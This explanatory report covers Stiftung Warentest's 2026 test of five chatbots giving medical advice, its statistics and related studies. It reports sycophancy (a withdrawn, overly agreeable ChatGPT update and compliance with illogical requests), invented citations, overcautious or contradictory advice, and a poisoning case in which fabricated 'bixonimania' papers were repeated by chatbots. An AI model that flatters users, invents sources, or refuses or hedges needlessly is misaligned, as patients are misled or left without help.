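# Stiftung Warentest's 2026 test of AI chatbots as medical advisers

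## What Stiftung Warentest published

Stiftung Warentest, a German consumer testing organisation, published a test of medical advice from AI chatbots in issue 8/2026 of its magazine. Its testers described symptoms to five chatbots (ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Meta AI and the Chinese DeepSeek), and medical specialists and a psychotherapist assessed the answers. Newspapers began reporting the results on 28 July 2026.

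Three of the five chatbots gave acceptable answers, with ChatGPT ahead of the others. The testers still recommend chatbots for health questions only with reservations, because the answers can be wrong and users cannot tell what happens to their data.

The foundation headed its press release "KI-Diagnosen: Hilfreich, aber nicht verlässlich" (AI diagnoses: helpful, but not reliable), and newspapers tended to pick up one half or the other. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Diagnose mit KI* ran under a headline saying that ChatGPT had proved convincing. *ChatGPT als Arzt?* (2026), in the Austrian daily Kurier, warned in its opening lines against relying on the answers. Gunnar Schwan, who led the test, held that some chatbots do give helpful suggestions but that people should still think hard before using them to check symptoms.

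Everything here about the test itself comes from press reports, chiefly Kurier's report and *Wie gut helfen KI-Chatbots bei Gesundheitsfragen?*, which Dieckmann (2026) wrote for the news agency dpa. Stiftung Warentest published the full article, with a template for putting questions to a chatbot, in its magazine and on its website, test.de.

### The foundation and its money

According to Stiftung Warentest, the German federal parliament established it in 1964 to give consumers impartial information about goods and services. It is a foundation under private law, founded by the Federal Republic, rather than a public authority or a membership association. Its main magazine, now also called Stiftung Warentest, has appeared since 1966 and sells about 285,000 copies. The foundation has carried out some 6,800 product tests and investigated about 2,800 services since it was established.

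Stiftung Warentest gets most of its money from readers. Its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2023* (2023), puts income for that year at 64.5 million euros. The two magazines, one on products and one on personal finance, brought in 58 percent of it, the website 13 percent and books 7 percent. The magazines carry no advertising. The foundation ended 2023 with a surplus of 3.7 million euros, but would have lost 3.1 million without the returns on its capital.

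That capital, 180 million euros, is meant to replace the yearly federal grant on which the foundation depended for decades. The grant gave whoever drew up the budget some power over it. In its *Jahresbericht 2016*, Stiftung Warentest welcomed parliament's decision to enlarge the capital so that it could do without the grant, and said it had aimed from the beginning to be independent of both manufacturers and state subsidies. The last grant, in 2023, was less than one percent of income. The state keeps a little influence on paper, because the foundation's statutes, the *Satzung* (2016), require the consent of the state, as founder, before the foundation sets up any new institution.

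The foundation's independence from manufacturers is slightly less clear-cut. About 9 percent of its income in 2023, 5.7 million euros, came from licensing its trademarks to companies, which use them to advertise their test results. A company with a bad grade has no reason to buy a licence, so part of the budget depends on good grades. Industry also has a say in what the foundation tests, because it holds six of the 18 seats on the advisory council, which can veto a planned project. Consumer representatives and independent experts hold six seats each. Neither fact suggests that anyone distorted a result, and the licence income is small compared with what readers pay.

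### How it tests and grades

For an ordinary product test, the foundation surveys the market, sets its selection criteria and buys the samples anonymously in shops so that manufacturers can't supply specially prepared ones. Staff draft a test programme, discuss it with an advisory panel of experts and send the final version to the manufacturers. An independent laboratory takes the measurements. The manufacturers see the objective data for their own products before the foundation weights the results, converts them into grades and publishes them.

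Services can't be taken to a laboratory, so trained testers often use them covertly, as customers, and record what happens. A chatbot that gives medical advice is closer to a service than to a product. In 2023 the foundation took five typical cases of poor eyesight to six large chains of opticians. All six did only an "adequate" job of fitting the frames, and four of them did no better at centring the lenses. The chatbot test works in much the same way, with experts assessing each provider's answers to the same handful of typical cases.

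Only ten of the 348 investigations the foundation counted in 2023, a count that includes market overviews and reports, concerned health. For the chatbot test, it brought in outside specialists to supply the medical judgement.

The procedure does not rule out mistakes. In April 2026 the newspaper taz reported that the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt had held the foundation liable for a faulty test of smoke detectors, after the test result had put a manufacturer in financial difficulty. A bad grade can do that much damage because so many people trust the foundation. In a November 2023 survey by the polling institute infratest dimap, 96 percent of Germans knew it and 74 percent had great or very great trust in its work. BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, describes it in the profile *Stiftung Warentest* as Germany's most important testing organisation. When a team under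 Marvin Kopka at the Technical University of Berlin developed a standard method for comparing digital health advisers, the study leader called it "a kind of 'Stiftung Warentest'", according to the news item *Dr. KI under the magnifying glass*.

Much of that trust rests on the five grades: *sehr gut* (very good), *gut* (good), *befriedigend* (satisfactory), *ausreichend* (adequate) and *mangelhaft* (unsatisfactory). Each comes with a decimal number, and lower is better, as with German school marks. A perfect score is 1.0, which two products achieved in 2023. *Severin WK 3410*, a page from the retailer Galaxus, reports that one model in a test of kettles earned 1.5 (very good) for boiling water and keeping it warm, but 2.0 (good) overall. The overall grade combines weighted scores, so a product that is excellent at its main job can still be marked down for other things.

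Neither Kurier nor Dieckmann gives an overall grade for the chatbots. Dieckmann writes that three of them gave acceptable answers. Kurier writes that three solved their tasks "im Wesentlichen gut" (essentially well). Here *gut* is better read as an everyday word, though a German reader could easily take it for the official grade. The foundation has formats without an overall grade. When it examines only some aspects of a product, it rates each one separately, and for medical subjects it often prefers a report that combines a sample investigation with a scientific assessment. Without a published grade, readers can't compare the chatbots with other products by grade. For example, in early 2025 the foundation tested symptom checkers, a rival type of product, and rated the two best, Ada and Symptomate, "good", but the published accounts of the chatbot test include no comparable rating.

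### What the testers were comparing

A chatbot is a general-purpose program, such as ChatGPT, that answers typed questions using a large language model. A company trains the model on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations, then trains it further to answer questions. Starting from the user's text, called the prompt, the model calculates how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. If someone types that their chest feels tight on the stairs and that the feeling goes away after a short rest, the model is likely to mention angina pectoris, chest pain from a heart that is getting too little blood. This is roughly because similar descriptions and the name of that illness occur together in the text it was trained on.

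Health advice for the public often urges caution because of how chatbots work. The news site stol.it's *Krankheitssymptome per KI checken* explains that the AI does not understand the content and only calculates probabilities, and Stiftung Warentest gives much the same reason for caution. This is weak evidence that the answers are unreliable, because a system that calculates probabilities may be right nearly always or hardly ever. The only way to find out is to test it on cases and count the correct answers. ChatGPT works this way, and it named the right illness in all five of the foundation's cases. The mechanism better explains why missing details cause errors. The model continues the text it has been given, so if the user leaves out an important detail, the answer fits a slightly different patient.

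A symptom checker is an app or website for medical self-assessment. It asks set questions and returns possible causes and advice. It will ask about a swollen leg, for example, if its makers considered that important, even when the user would never have thought to mention it. A chatbot can look much the same, but its user largely decides what to mention.

Both kinds of program can offer a suspected diagnosis (*Verdachtsdiagnose*), the illness that best fits the symptoms described, before any examination. Doctors also form one while listening to a patient, but they can then listen to the heart, take blood or order a scan, and may drop it within minutes. The program has only the description. The testers counted a suspected diagnosis as correct if it named the illness they had in mind when they wrote the case, and they credited ChatGPT with five correct ones.

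Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care, from self-care at home to emergency treatment. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System*, an article about research at the Technical University of Berlin, describes three options that people weigh up with ChatGPT's help: get medical attention immediately, seek medical advice, or wait and see. Dennstädt's *ChatGPT Health* describes a finer scale for the health service of that name, which OpenAI introduced in January 2026. The scale runs from treatment at home, through seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, to going for help immediately.

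Stiftung Warentest asked for two things in each case, the illness and a sensible recommendation about what to do, because a program can get one right and the other wrong. If it correctly suspects angina pectoris in a patient whose chest pain is new and getting worse, but suggests an appointment next month, the correct diagnosis does little to help the patient. This error is called under-triage, which means advising less urgent care than the case needs. Over-triage means advising more urgent care than needed, such as sending someone with a simple bladder infection to an emergency department. It is usually less dangerous for the patient, but it takes up time and beds that others need. Programs also sometimes name the wrong illness but still send the patient to the right place in time.

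### How far people trust the answers

Alongside the test results, the Stuttgarter Zeitung cited a representative survey by Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, which found that more than half of AI chatbot users trust the chatbots' answers about health questions and symptoms. The survey figure covers only chatbot users, who have presumably had some good experience with the programs, so it doesn't directly measure trust among the rest of the population. People who trust a chatbot's explanation of a symptom may also still see a doctor about it.

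The survey result also groups "such systems" together, as most users probably do. Stiftung Warentest's result gives a reason to separate them, since two of the five chatbots had weaknesses that the other three did not show to the same degree. The testers marked those two down for faults including self-contradictory advice and responses that were too general or too cautious. A user who has learned to trust one chatbot and then asks another, perhaps because it is built into an app already on their phone, carries that trust over to a product that may not warrant it.

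Habit seems to explain much of why people ask chatbots about their health. According to stol.it, people who would have typed a twitching eyelid or constipation into a search engine a year or two ago may now ask an AI for a first idea of what is wrong. Dieckmann calls this almost a reflex. Users want to know whether they need a doctor and, if so, how soon. A search engine gives them a list of pages to compare and apply to their own case. A chatbot responds to their own description in a few sentences, which is more convenient but leaves them with less to compare when the response is wrong.

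## Choosing the chatbots and writing the cases

Stiftung Warentest chose five widely used general-purpose chatbots and put its questions to the free standard version of each. Researchers have tended to choose mostly the same chatbots. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a study in JAMA Network Open that covered ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, with Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in place of Meta AI. A study led from the University of California at Los Angeles included both Meta AI and Grok but not Claude, according to *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Stiftung Warentest did not test ChatGPT Health, a specialised service that OpenAI launched in January 2026 but did not initially offer in the European Union.

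### Free versions and changing models

Most people who ask a chatbot about a medical problem use the free version, so it is the sensible one to test. A free account also lets the testers stay as anonymous as they would be buying a product in a shop. However, companies usually reserve their strongest models, or more generous use of them, for subscribers. The results therefore apply only to the free versions, which may be some way behind the best that each company sells.

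Even the free version of a chatbot can include more than one model. In 2025, for example, ChatGPT switched free users to a smaller model after a certain number of messages, so two people using the same app on the same evening could get answers from different models.

The bigger difficulty is that a chatbot, unlike a kettle, can change after the foundation has tested it. The company can put a new model behind the same name and web address overnight, and most users will not notice. Neither Kurier nor Dieckmann names the models tested or gives the dates of the tests, so readers of these reports can't tell which of the five products have changed since, or what replaced the tested models. As of December 2026, it is safest to assume that some have changed.

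Researchers have the same problem. The JAMA Network Open study ran from January to December 2025 and spanned several chatbot updates. The Los Angeles team questioned the chatbots in February 2025 and published its results in 2026. New models are usually better than the ones they replace, so old results may be too pessimistic. But updates can also make a chatbot worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the chatbot excessively agreeable, which is dangerous in a medical adviser.

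### The five illnesses and what a good answer contains

The testers invented five patients, each with typical symptoms of one illness: a herniated disc, angina pectoris, depression, a bladder infection or restless legs syndrome. The press reports don't include the cases or the marking scheme, but clinical guidance indicates roughly what each answer needed to contain.

In a **herniated disc**, part of a worn disc between two vertebrae pushes outwards and can press on the root of a nerve. The typical symptom is sciatica, a pain that runs from the lower back or buttock down the leg, often with tingling or numbness. According to a German review, *Lumbar Disc Herniation* (2024), symptoms resolve within 6 to 12 weeks in 60 to 80 percent of patients, and guidelines recommend treatment without surgery for that long unless the patient has significant nerve damage.

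A few patients need to see a doctor or go to hospital quickly. IQWiG's *Rücken- und Kreuzschmerzen*, a guide from the German institute that assesses medical evidence, lists trouble passing urine or stools, numbness in the genital area and paralysis of the leg muscles among the warning signs. Bladder and bowel problems can mean that the disc is crushing the bundle of nerves at the base of the spine (cauda equina syndrome), which happens in 1 to 1.5 percent of cases according to another review also called *Lumbar disc herniation*. IQWiG's guide for patients considering surgery, *Bandscheibenvorfall im unteren Rücken*, says that surgeons always operate then, and also when muscles have weakened. IQWiG's *Low back pain* adds pain after an accident to the warning signs. A good answer names the disc as the likely cause, says that the pain will probably subside, suggests an ordinary appointment and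 lists the signs of an emergency. Germany's national back-pain guideline is of limited use for judging the answers because it dates from 2017, is under revision and deals with back pain that has no specific cause.

**Angina pectoris** is chest pain usually caused by narrowed coronary arteries. Patients feel pressure or tightness behind the breastbone, which sometimes spreads to the arm, neck or jaw. It comes on with exertion or stress and eases within minutes of rest. Under the European Society of Cardiology's guidelines of 2023 and 2024, the urgency depends on the pattern of symptoms. Someone with stable, predictable symptoms needs a prompt appointment and heart tests, while pain that is new and severe, comes at rest or keeps getting worse may be the start of a heart attack. A good answer has to distinguish clearly between the two and tell the patient to ring 112 if the pain does not go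 away.

**Depression.** Germany's 2022 national guideline describes low mood, loss of interest and lack of energy lasting at least two weeks, often with poor sleep, poor concentration or guilt. Suicidal thoughts raise the urgency most, especially when the person has a plan. A good answer suggests seeing a family doctor or psychotherapist, mentions that a physical illness such as an underactive thyroid can cause similar symptoms, and gives a crisis contact.

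**Bladder infection.** Bacteria inflame the bladder, which causes burning when passing urine, a frequent urge to go and pain above the pubic bone. Fever, chills or pain in the side suggest that the infection has reached the kidneys, and the patient needs to see a doctor the same day. Men and pregnant women should also see a doctor. For otherwise healthy women with mild or moderate symptoms, the 2024 German guideline allows treating only the symptoms, for instance with ibuprofen, instead of using an antibiotic. The right advice therefore depends on facts beyond the bladder symptoms, such as sex and pregnancy, and a good answer asks about them or gives advice for each possibility.

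People with restless legs syndrome feel an urge to move their legs, usually with unpleasant sensations. The urge begins or worsens at rest, improves with movement and is strongest in the evening or at night. The disorder is bothersome but not dangerous, whereas one swollen, warm and painful leg would suggest a blood clot and need immediate attention. A good answer follows the German neurologists' 2022 guideline by recommending a routine appointment and a blood test for iron, because a lack of iron can bring on the symptoms. It also follows the guideline by asking about medicines, since some antidepressants make the symptoms worse.

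The five cases are a reasonable set. They range in urgency from a routine appointment to a possible ambulance call, and many people with restless legs syndrome could not name it themselves, so a correct suggestion would help them. However, all five are common adult illnesses that a patient can describe well in words. A rash is harder to describe, and a rare disease or two illnesses at once would be harder to recognise.

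### What five correct answers can prove

ChatGPT named the right illness in all five cases, but a chatbot that sometimes gets such cases wrong could do the same. If a chatbot is right in a share *p* of cases like these, its chance of getting five separate cases right is *p*⁵. That chance is 59 percent for a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time and about 33 percent for one that is right 80 percent of the time.

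The exact 95 percent confidence interval (statisticians call it the Clopper–Pearson interval) turns this round. It collects all the values of *p* that the result does not make implausible. A 95 percent interval leaves out 5 percent, half at each end, so the lower limit is the value of *p* at which a perfect score would happen just 2.5 percent of the time:

*p*⁵ = 0.025, and therefore *p* = 0.025^(1/5) ≈ 0.478.

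The upper limit is 100 percent, because ChatGPT made no mistakes. Five correct answers out of five are compatible with any true rate from about 48 percent up, so even a chatbot that gets four cases in ten wrong could achieve this score. More cases narrow the interval quickly. For 50 correct answers out of 50, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/50), or 93 percent. Perfect scores become rare in long tests, so the table also includes a chatbot that gets four in five right.

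| Number of cases | Interval if all are correct | Interval if four in five are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% to 100% | 28% to 99% |
| 50 | 93% to 100% | 66% to 90% |
| 500 | 99% to 100% | 76% to 83% |

The study of ChatGPT Health that Dennstädt described used 60 cases from 21 medical fields. A perfect score on those cases would have put the lower limit at 94 percent.

The chatbots' ranking is even less certain than the winner's score. If all five were equally good, each right 80 percent of the time with independent errors, there would still be an 86 percent chance that at least one would get a perfect score and look like the best. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two such small scores, a rival would have to get four of the five cases wrong for its difference from ChatGPT to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

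These figures are, if anything, generous. The testers picked five illnesses and wrote typical symptoms for each, but the calculation assumes that they drew their cases at random from a larger pool. The interval therefore covers at most other typical cases of common illnesses, not untypical ones.

A test with five cases is still good at finding gross failures. If a chatbot did not recognise a typical case of angina, that alone would be reason to warn people about it. The specialists also read whole answers, and a single answer is enough to show that a chatbot contradicts itself. But five cases can't support a percentage, or a firm ranking of chatbots whose results lie close together.

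The ranking also depends on how the testers combined their judgements, and the press reports do not give the weighting. A chatbot that names every illness but gives vague advice could finish above or below one that misses an illness but gives excellent advice, depending on the weighting. It is also unclear whether the specialists knew which chatbot had written each answer, or whether more than one specialist marked it. Both matter when differences are small, because a specialist who expects ChatGPT to do well may judge its answers more favourably.

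### Why one answer per case is not enough

A chatbot picks among probable words, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Often only the wording differs, but sometimes an early word choice changes the rest of the answer, and the patient is told to "wait and see" instead of "see a doctor today".

A single run can miss an occasional dangerous answer. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one out of ten answers to the angina case, a tester who asks once has a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Ten runs would reveal the fault about 65 percent of the time. Kurier and Dieckmann do not say how often the testers put each case to each chatbot. If the testers did so only once, a perfect score would partly reflect luck.

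Repetition can't replace more cases, though. Ten runs of five cases produce 50 answers, but answers to the same case tend to be similar. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per case and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between answers to the same case. If the chatbot always gives the same verdict on a case, *ρ* is 1 and the 50 answers provide only as much information as five independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, they provide as much as about nine. A good test needs many cases to measure a chatbot's knowledge and several runs of each to show whether a user can rely on a single answer.

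Researchers have found that consistency is a problem. Marvin Kopka, the Berlin researcher behind the standard test method, examined several versions of ChatGPT for accuracy and consistency and warned of shortcomings. But he also told Töpfer (2026), in an interview in *Studie*, that he basically trusts AI on health questions, within limits. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, likewise found that language models gave inaccurate and inconsistent answers when members of the public used them for self-diagnosis, even though the models do well on medical benchmarks.

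Some chatbots can draw on a user's earlier conversations. If a tester describes chest pain on Monday and low mood on Tuesday from the same account, the first conversation may influence the second answer. Testers can avoid this by starting each case in a new chat with memory switched off. The press reports do not say whether Stiftung Warentest did this.

### Textbook patients and real ones

Each test case was a case vignette, a short written description of a patient with a known correct answer. Kopka's slides *Vergleich von Ersteinschätzungssystemen* (2026) order the ways of testing such programs from most controlled to most realistic: vignettes written by experts, vignettes from the patient's point of view, studies with users, entry of past patients' cases, and use in everyday care. Stiftung Warentest's test was at or near the controlled end.

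Invented cases let the testers give all five chatbots exactly the same description, which makes the comparison fair. The correct answer is also certain, because the testers decided on it before they wrote the case. With real patients, somebody has to establish the right answer afterwards, through examinations that may leave doubt.

However, typical cases are easier to diagnose than typical patients. A textbook patient with angina reports pressure behind the breastbone on exertion, while a real one may complain of tiredness and a sore jaw, mention an old shoulder injury and forget to say that the symptoms come on when climbing stairs. According to *Dr. KI under the magnifying glass*, Kopka's team at the Technical University of Berlin objected that the idealised textbook cases in earlier tests rarely occur in reality. The team used real patient cases instead.

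Real patients also leave things out. Kerstin Denecke, a professor of medical informatics, told Stiftung Warentest that users often do not give their age or sex, or type only the symptoms that fit what they suspect or fear. They may also be less forthcoming with a machine. The University of Würzburg (2026) reported a study in which people described their symptoms less well to an AI than to medical professionals.

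The press reports don't give the wording of the five cases, which makes the results harder to interpret. The prompt that Stiftung Warentest recommends to its readers includes age, sex, previous illnesses, the place and duration of the symptoms and the circumstances in which they occur. It also asks for a numbered list of probable diagnoses, with reasons, the urgency of each and the right kind of doctor. If the testers wrote their own cases in that much detail, they measured what a chatbot can do for a careful user. Five correct answers would be considerably more impressive if the testers typed only two vague sentences, as many people would.

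Other tests show how much the results depend on this choice. The JAMA Network Open researchers also used textbook material, 29 cases based on the Merck Manual, a standard medical reference, but posed them roughly as a teacher might to medical students. A case might begin with little more than a woman of 30 who has abdominal pain. The chatbots tended to jump to conclusions and went wrong 80 percent of the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. When the Los Angeles team deliberately wrote questions that pushed chatbots towards misinformation, half the answers were poor, CIDRAP reported. Neither figure contradicts ChatGPT's five out of five, because the three tests set different tasks.

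The cases also include few, if any, patients who don't need a doctor. Four of the five illnesses call for an appointment sooner or later. The fifth, a bladder infection, could be treated at home only if the testers made the patient an otherwise healthy, non-pregnant woman with mild symptoms. A program that replied "see a doctor" to every message would therefore get the basic recommendation right in at least four cases.

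Language models almost always advise people to see a doctor, according to Kopka (2026) in *Chatbot versagt im Lotsendienst*, an article in a magazine published by the health insurer AOK. The testers could penalise exaggerated urgency within a case, such as recommending an ambulance for restless legs, and they did mark chatbots down for excessive caution. But to find out whether a chatbot can tell someone to stay at home, they would have needed a patient with a cold or a mild muscle strain. For many users, advice to stay at home is the most useful thing a chatbot could offer, since it would save them an afternoon in a waiting room.

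## Judging the diagnoses and the advice

The medical specialists and the psychotherapist had to judge both the suspected diagnosis and the recommendation in each case. The diagnosis is easier to mark, because a specialist only has to look for the intended illness in the answer. It is mainly hard to mark when a chatbot lists several possibilities, as the foundation's own recommended prompt asks it to do. If restless legs syndrome comes third, behind poor circulation and a trapped nerve, only a lenient marker would count the answer as correct. Neither Kurier nor Dieckmann gives the rule the specialists followed.

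Marking advice takes more judgement, because two competent doctors may disagree about whether a patient with sciatica should see someone this week or wait a fortnight. Researchers usually ask at least two people to mark the same answers and then check how often they agree. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, information quality, and readability of publicly accessible LLM-based chatbots* compares five chatbots on questions about concussion and other brain injuries, and reports high agreement between its raters. So experts can mark chatbots' medical advice fairly consistently, at least when they use an agreed scale.

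### How the five chatbots did

ChatGPT came first, followed by Claude and DeepSeek. Kurier reports that ChatGPT recognised all five illnesses, gave advice that fitted the symptoms and, in the urgent cases, told the patient to get medical help quickly. The press reports give the number of correct diagnoses only for ChatGPT.

Dieckmann does not name the two chatbots that showed weaknesses. If the three acceptable ones are the three that Kurier puts at the top, the weak ones were Gemini and Meta AI. This inference is fairly safe because both journalists were reporting on the same magazine article, but it doesn't show which of the two made which mistakes, or which came last.

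The specialists took off points for advice that contradicted itself and for responses that were too general or too cautious. To use invented examples, a chatbot would contradict itself if it told a patient with chest pain to make an appointment next week and, three paragraphs later, to call an ambulance. It would be too general if it replied that leg pain has many causes and that a doctor can help, and too cautious if it sent someone with restless legs to an emergency department. Contradictory advice is probably the worst of these faults for patients, because they may follow whichever part is more convenient.

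All of these are faults in the advice. Dieckmann mentions them only as examples, so Gemini or Meta AI may also have missed an illness. But a failure to recognise angina would have been the most newsworthy result of the test, and neither report mentions anything like it. The two weaker chatbots may well have named most of the illnesses and lost their points on the advice they gave. All five chatbots, including these two, reacted appropriately to suicidal thoughts.

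### A harsher verdict in BMJ Open

In April 2026 the medical journal BMJ Open published a study with a much worse result. Nicholas Tiller and his Los Angeles colleagues, whose questions pushed chatbots towards misinformation, asked five chatbots 50 questions each. Four of these were among the five that Stiftung Warentest tested.

The researchers chose five subjects on which false claims are common: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They wrote ten questions on each, both closed and open. According to the publisher's press release, BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, closed questions required a predefined response, often with a single correct answer that matched the scientific consensus, while open questions typically required a list. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* reports that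 the questions included whether 5G causes cancer and how much raw milk to drink for the health benefits. The raw milk question assumes there are benefits, so a good answer has to begin by rejecting that premise.

HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports that two experts rated each answer as not problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic, using criteria fixed in advance. An answer counted as problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a lay person to an ineffective treatment or to harm. The experts looked at accuracy and completeness, and watched for false balance, which means presenting an unscientific claim as one side of an open debate. Tiller cited an answer from Grok about COVID-19 vaccines as an example.

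Of the 250 answers, 75 (30 percent) were somewhat problematic and 49 (19.6 percent) were highly problematic, for a total of 49.6 percent. The Philadelphia Inquirer understated the result when it wrote that one in five of the wrong answers was dangerous. The highly problematic answers made up about one in five of all the answers and about two in five of the problematic ones.

The chatbots did much worse on open questions than on closed ones. Open questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers, but only 51 of the 126 answers without problems. A chatbot choosing between given responses can only go wrong by picking the wrong one, whereas a chatbot asked to list, say, alternative treatments can include a bad item among several good ones.

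Performance also varied by subject. On Tiller and colleagues' standardised scores, where lower is better, the chatbots did best on vaccines (−2.57) and cancer (−2.12), followed by stem cells (+1.25), athletic performance (+3.74) and nutrition (+4.35). A likely reason is that health authorities and cancer charities have published a lot of careful text on vaccines and cancer, while supplement sellers have written much of the text on muscle growth and diet.

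The chatbots differed less. The researchers found no significant difference in overall quality between the five, although Gemini gave the fewest highly problematic answers and the most unproblematic ones, and Grok gave more highly problematic answers than chance would explain. BMJ Group puts Grok's highly problematic answers at 29 out of 50. That can hardly be right, because it would leave only 20 for the other four chatbots combined, and overall quality would then have differed a lot. The 29 probably includes the somewhat problematic answers. Fifty questions are also too few to distinguish chatbots of similar quality. If half of a chatbot's 50 answers are problematic, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 36 to 64 percent.

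The team also asked the chatbots for scientific references, which were poor. The median completeness score was 40 percent, and no chatbot produced a fully accurate list, because all of them made up some citations or details. Their answers were hard to read, at a level suited to university students. The chatbots nearly always sounded certain, and they declined to answer only two of 250 questions. Both refusals came from Meta AI, to questions about anabolic steroids and alternatives to chemotherapy.

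Tiller told The Philadelphia Inquirer that both refusals were reasonable and that such restraint was "unbelievably infrequent". Stiftung Warentest's specialists took off points for excessive caution. These judgments are compatible because a person asking for the best steroid and a person with a burning bladder need different things from an adviser. But making a chatbot more hesitant on all questions would probably improve its result in Tiller's test and worsen it in Stiftung Warentest's.

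The researchers acknowledge that they examined only five chatbots, in February 2025, and that the products change quickly. They also acknowledge that they wrote their questions to stress-test the chatbots, which may have overstated how often ordinary users get problematic answers. This second limit is serious for anyone quoting the 50 percent figure, because it measures how chatbots handle difficult questions, and nobody knows how often people ask questions like these.

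### Why the two tests disagree

Most of the gap comes from the difference between the tasks. Textbooks, hospital websites and patient forums largely agree on the typical symptoms of well-known illnesses, which helps a chatbot trained on them. The same sources disagree about raw milk or stem cell injections, and the mistaken ones may outnumber the correct ones. Tiller's team notes that chatbots draw on question-and-answer forums and social media, and that the scientific text they are trained on is usually limited to freely accessible articles, which make up 30 to 50 percent of published studies.

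The wording of the questions had a similar effect. The invented patients described symptoms, such as a pain in the leg, with no particular answer in mind. Many of Tiller's questions steered towards a wrong answer, and chatbots are easily steered. In an earlier study in npj Digital Medicine, cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer, several models initially went along with up to 100 percent of illogical medical requests because they are trained to be helpful.

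The standards also differed. Stiftung Warentest could rate an answer as essentially good even if it left something out, while in the audit an omission could be enough to make an answer somewhat problematic. The audit's demand for references also made the chatbots look worse, but BMJ Group describes the reference scores separately from the three categories, so invented citations do not seem to account for the 50 percent. Patients asking about back pain rarely want references, and the prompt that the foundation recommends doesn't ask for them.

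Stiftung Warentest published its test almost a year and a half after Tiller's team had questioned its chatbots, and companies had replaced most of those models by then. Tests of later models suggest some progress. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, a study of questions about a wrist injury, 8 of 44 answers contained something inaccurate or misleading. Four came from Gemini 3.5 Flash and four from Microsoft's Copilot, with none from ChatGPT 5.5 or the search chatbot Perplexity. The researchers judged none of the 44 potentially harmful. The questions may explain as much of the improvement as the models do, since they weren't designed to mislead. The study of brain injuries mentioned above also found most answers safe, but 27 combinations of chatbot and question produced potentially harmful ones, including overly reassuring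 statements about scans and premature advice about returning to sport or driving.

Invented references are a more persistent fault. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, about a common skin disease, reports that 18 to 50 percent of ChatGPT's references and 10 to 58 percent of DeepSeek's were fabricated, depending on the question group. Claude gave no specific references for 70 percent of the questions, which is safer than inventing them.

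A study by Draelos and colleagues, cited in the rosacea comparison, falls between the two verdicts. They gave four models ordinary patient requests for medical advice, not trick questions, and rated 21.6 percent of Claude's answers as problematic, against 43.2 percent for Meta's Llama. Between 5 and 13 percent of answers were unsafe. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in the journal eClinicalMedicine, gives examples from what appears to be the same study: one answer recommended water for infants, and another described heartburn as probably harmless without considering the patient's history. The rate of bad answers in that generation of models was well below Tiller's worst figures but still far from zero.

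### Other tests put the chatbots in a different order

ChatGPT often doesn't lead in other tests, which suggests that it isn't simply the best medical adviser of the five. Gemini, for example, did best in Tiller's test, though it was probably one of the two weak chatbots in the German one.

The British consumer organisation Which? asked each of six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, travel and consumer rights as well as health and diet. Gemini scored 69 percent, ChatGPT 64 and Meta AI 55, according to TechRound. In *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, Gemini had the highest median on DISCERN, a questionnaire for rating written health information, followed by ChatGPT, with DeepSeek well behind both. *Performance evaluation of large language models in bladder cancer patient education Q&A* reports almost the reverse order. Its researchers scored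 answers from 0 to 3 against clinical guidelines, and Gemini came last of five because it left out more of the important information.

| Test | What the raters judged | Order among Stiftung Warentest's five |
|---|---|---|
| Stiftung Warentest | Diagnosis and advice in five cases | ChatGPT, then Claude and DeepSeek, then (inferred) Gemini and Meta AI |
| Tiller and colleagues | Answers on subjects prone to misinformation | Gemini best, no significant overall difference |
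| Which?, in TechRound | Consumer questions, some about health | Gemini 69%, ChatGPT 64%, Meta AI 55% |
| *Safety and quality of public chatbots* | Quality of information on lung cancer (DISCERN) | Gemini 70.8, ChatGPT 62.6, DeepSeek 52.6 |
| *Performance evaluation of large language models* | Agreement with bladder cancer guidelines | ChatGPT 2.63, DeepSeek 2.41, Gemini 1.49 |

Some of this inconsistency is due to chance, some to different versions of the products, and some to the criteria. Text scores higher on DISCERN if it names its sources and sets out the treatment options, so a chatbot can do well with long, well-organised answers whether or not it would recognise a slipped disc. Meta's products come last more often than the others, in the Which? test and in Draelos's study, which fits the inference about the German test. Gemini's results are inconsistent. Stiftung Warentest's test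 gives readers reason to trust ChatGPT with a typical description of symptoms, but much less reason to think that Gemini is a worse source of health information in general.

### Does it matter that chatbots calculate probabilities?

Stiftung Warentest's basic objection to chatbots, that they only calculate probabilities, applies to all five. In Kurier's summary of the objection, chatbots have no medical understanding and can therefore misjudge symptoms or overlook important dangers. Tiller and colleagues likewise write in the BMJ Group release that chatbots "do not reason or weigh evidence".

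A model trained to produce likely continuations can reproduce a false statement if enough people repeat it. In 2024 researchers invented an eye condition, "bixonimania", and posted fabricated studies of it online. The studies named a university that does not exist, and one included a statement that the whole paper was made up. Within weeks chatbots were mentioning bixonimania to users who described sore eyes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A study in the Lancet in January 2026 suggested that this was not an isolated case. The most reliable chatbot tested accepted more than 10 percent of fabricated claims, and the worst accepted more than half.

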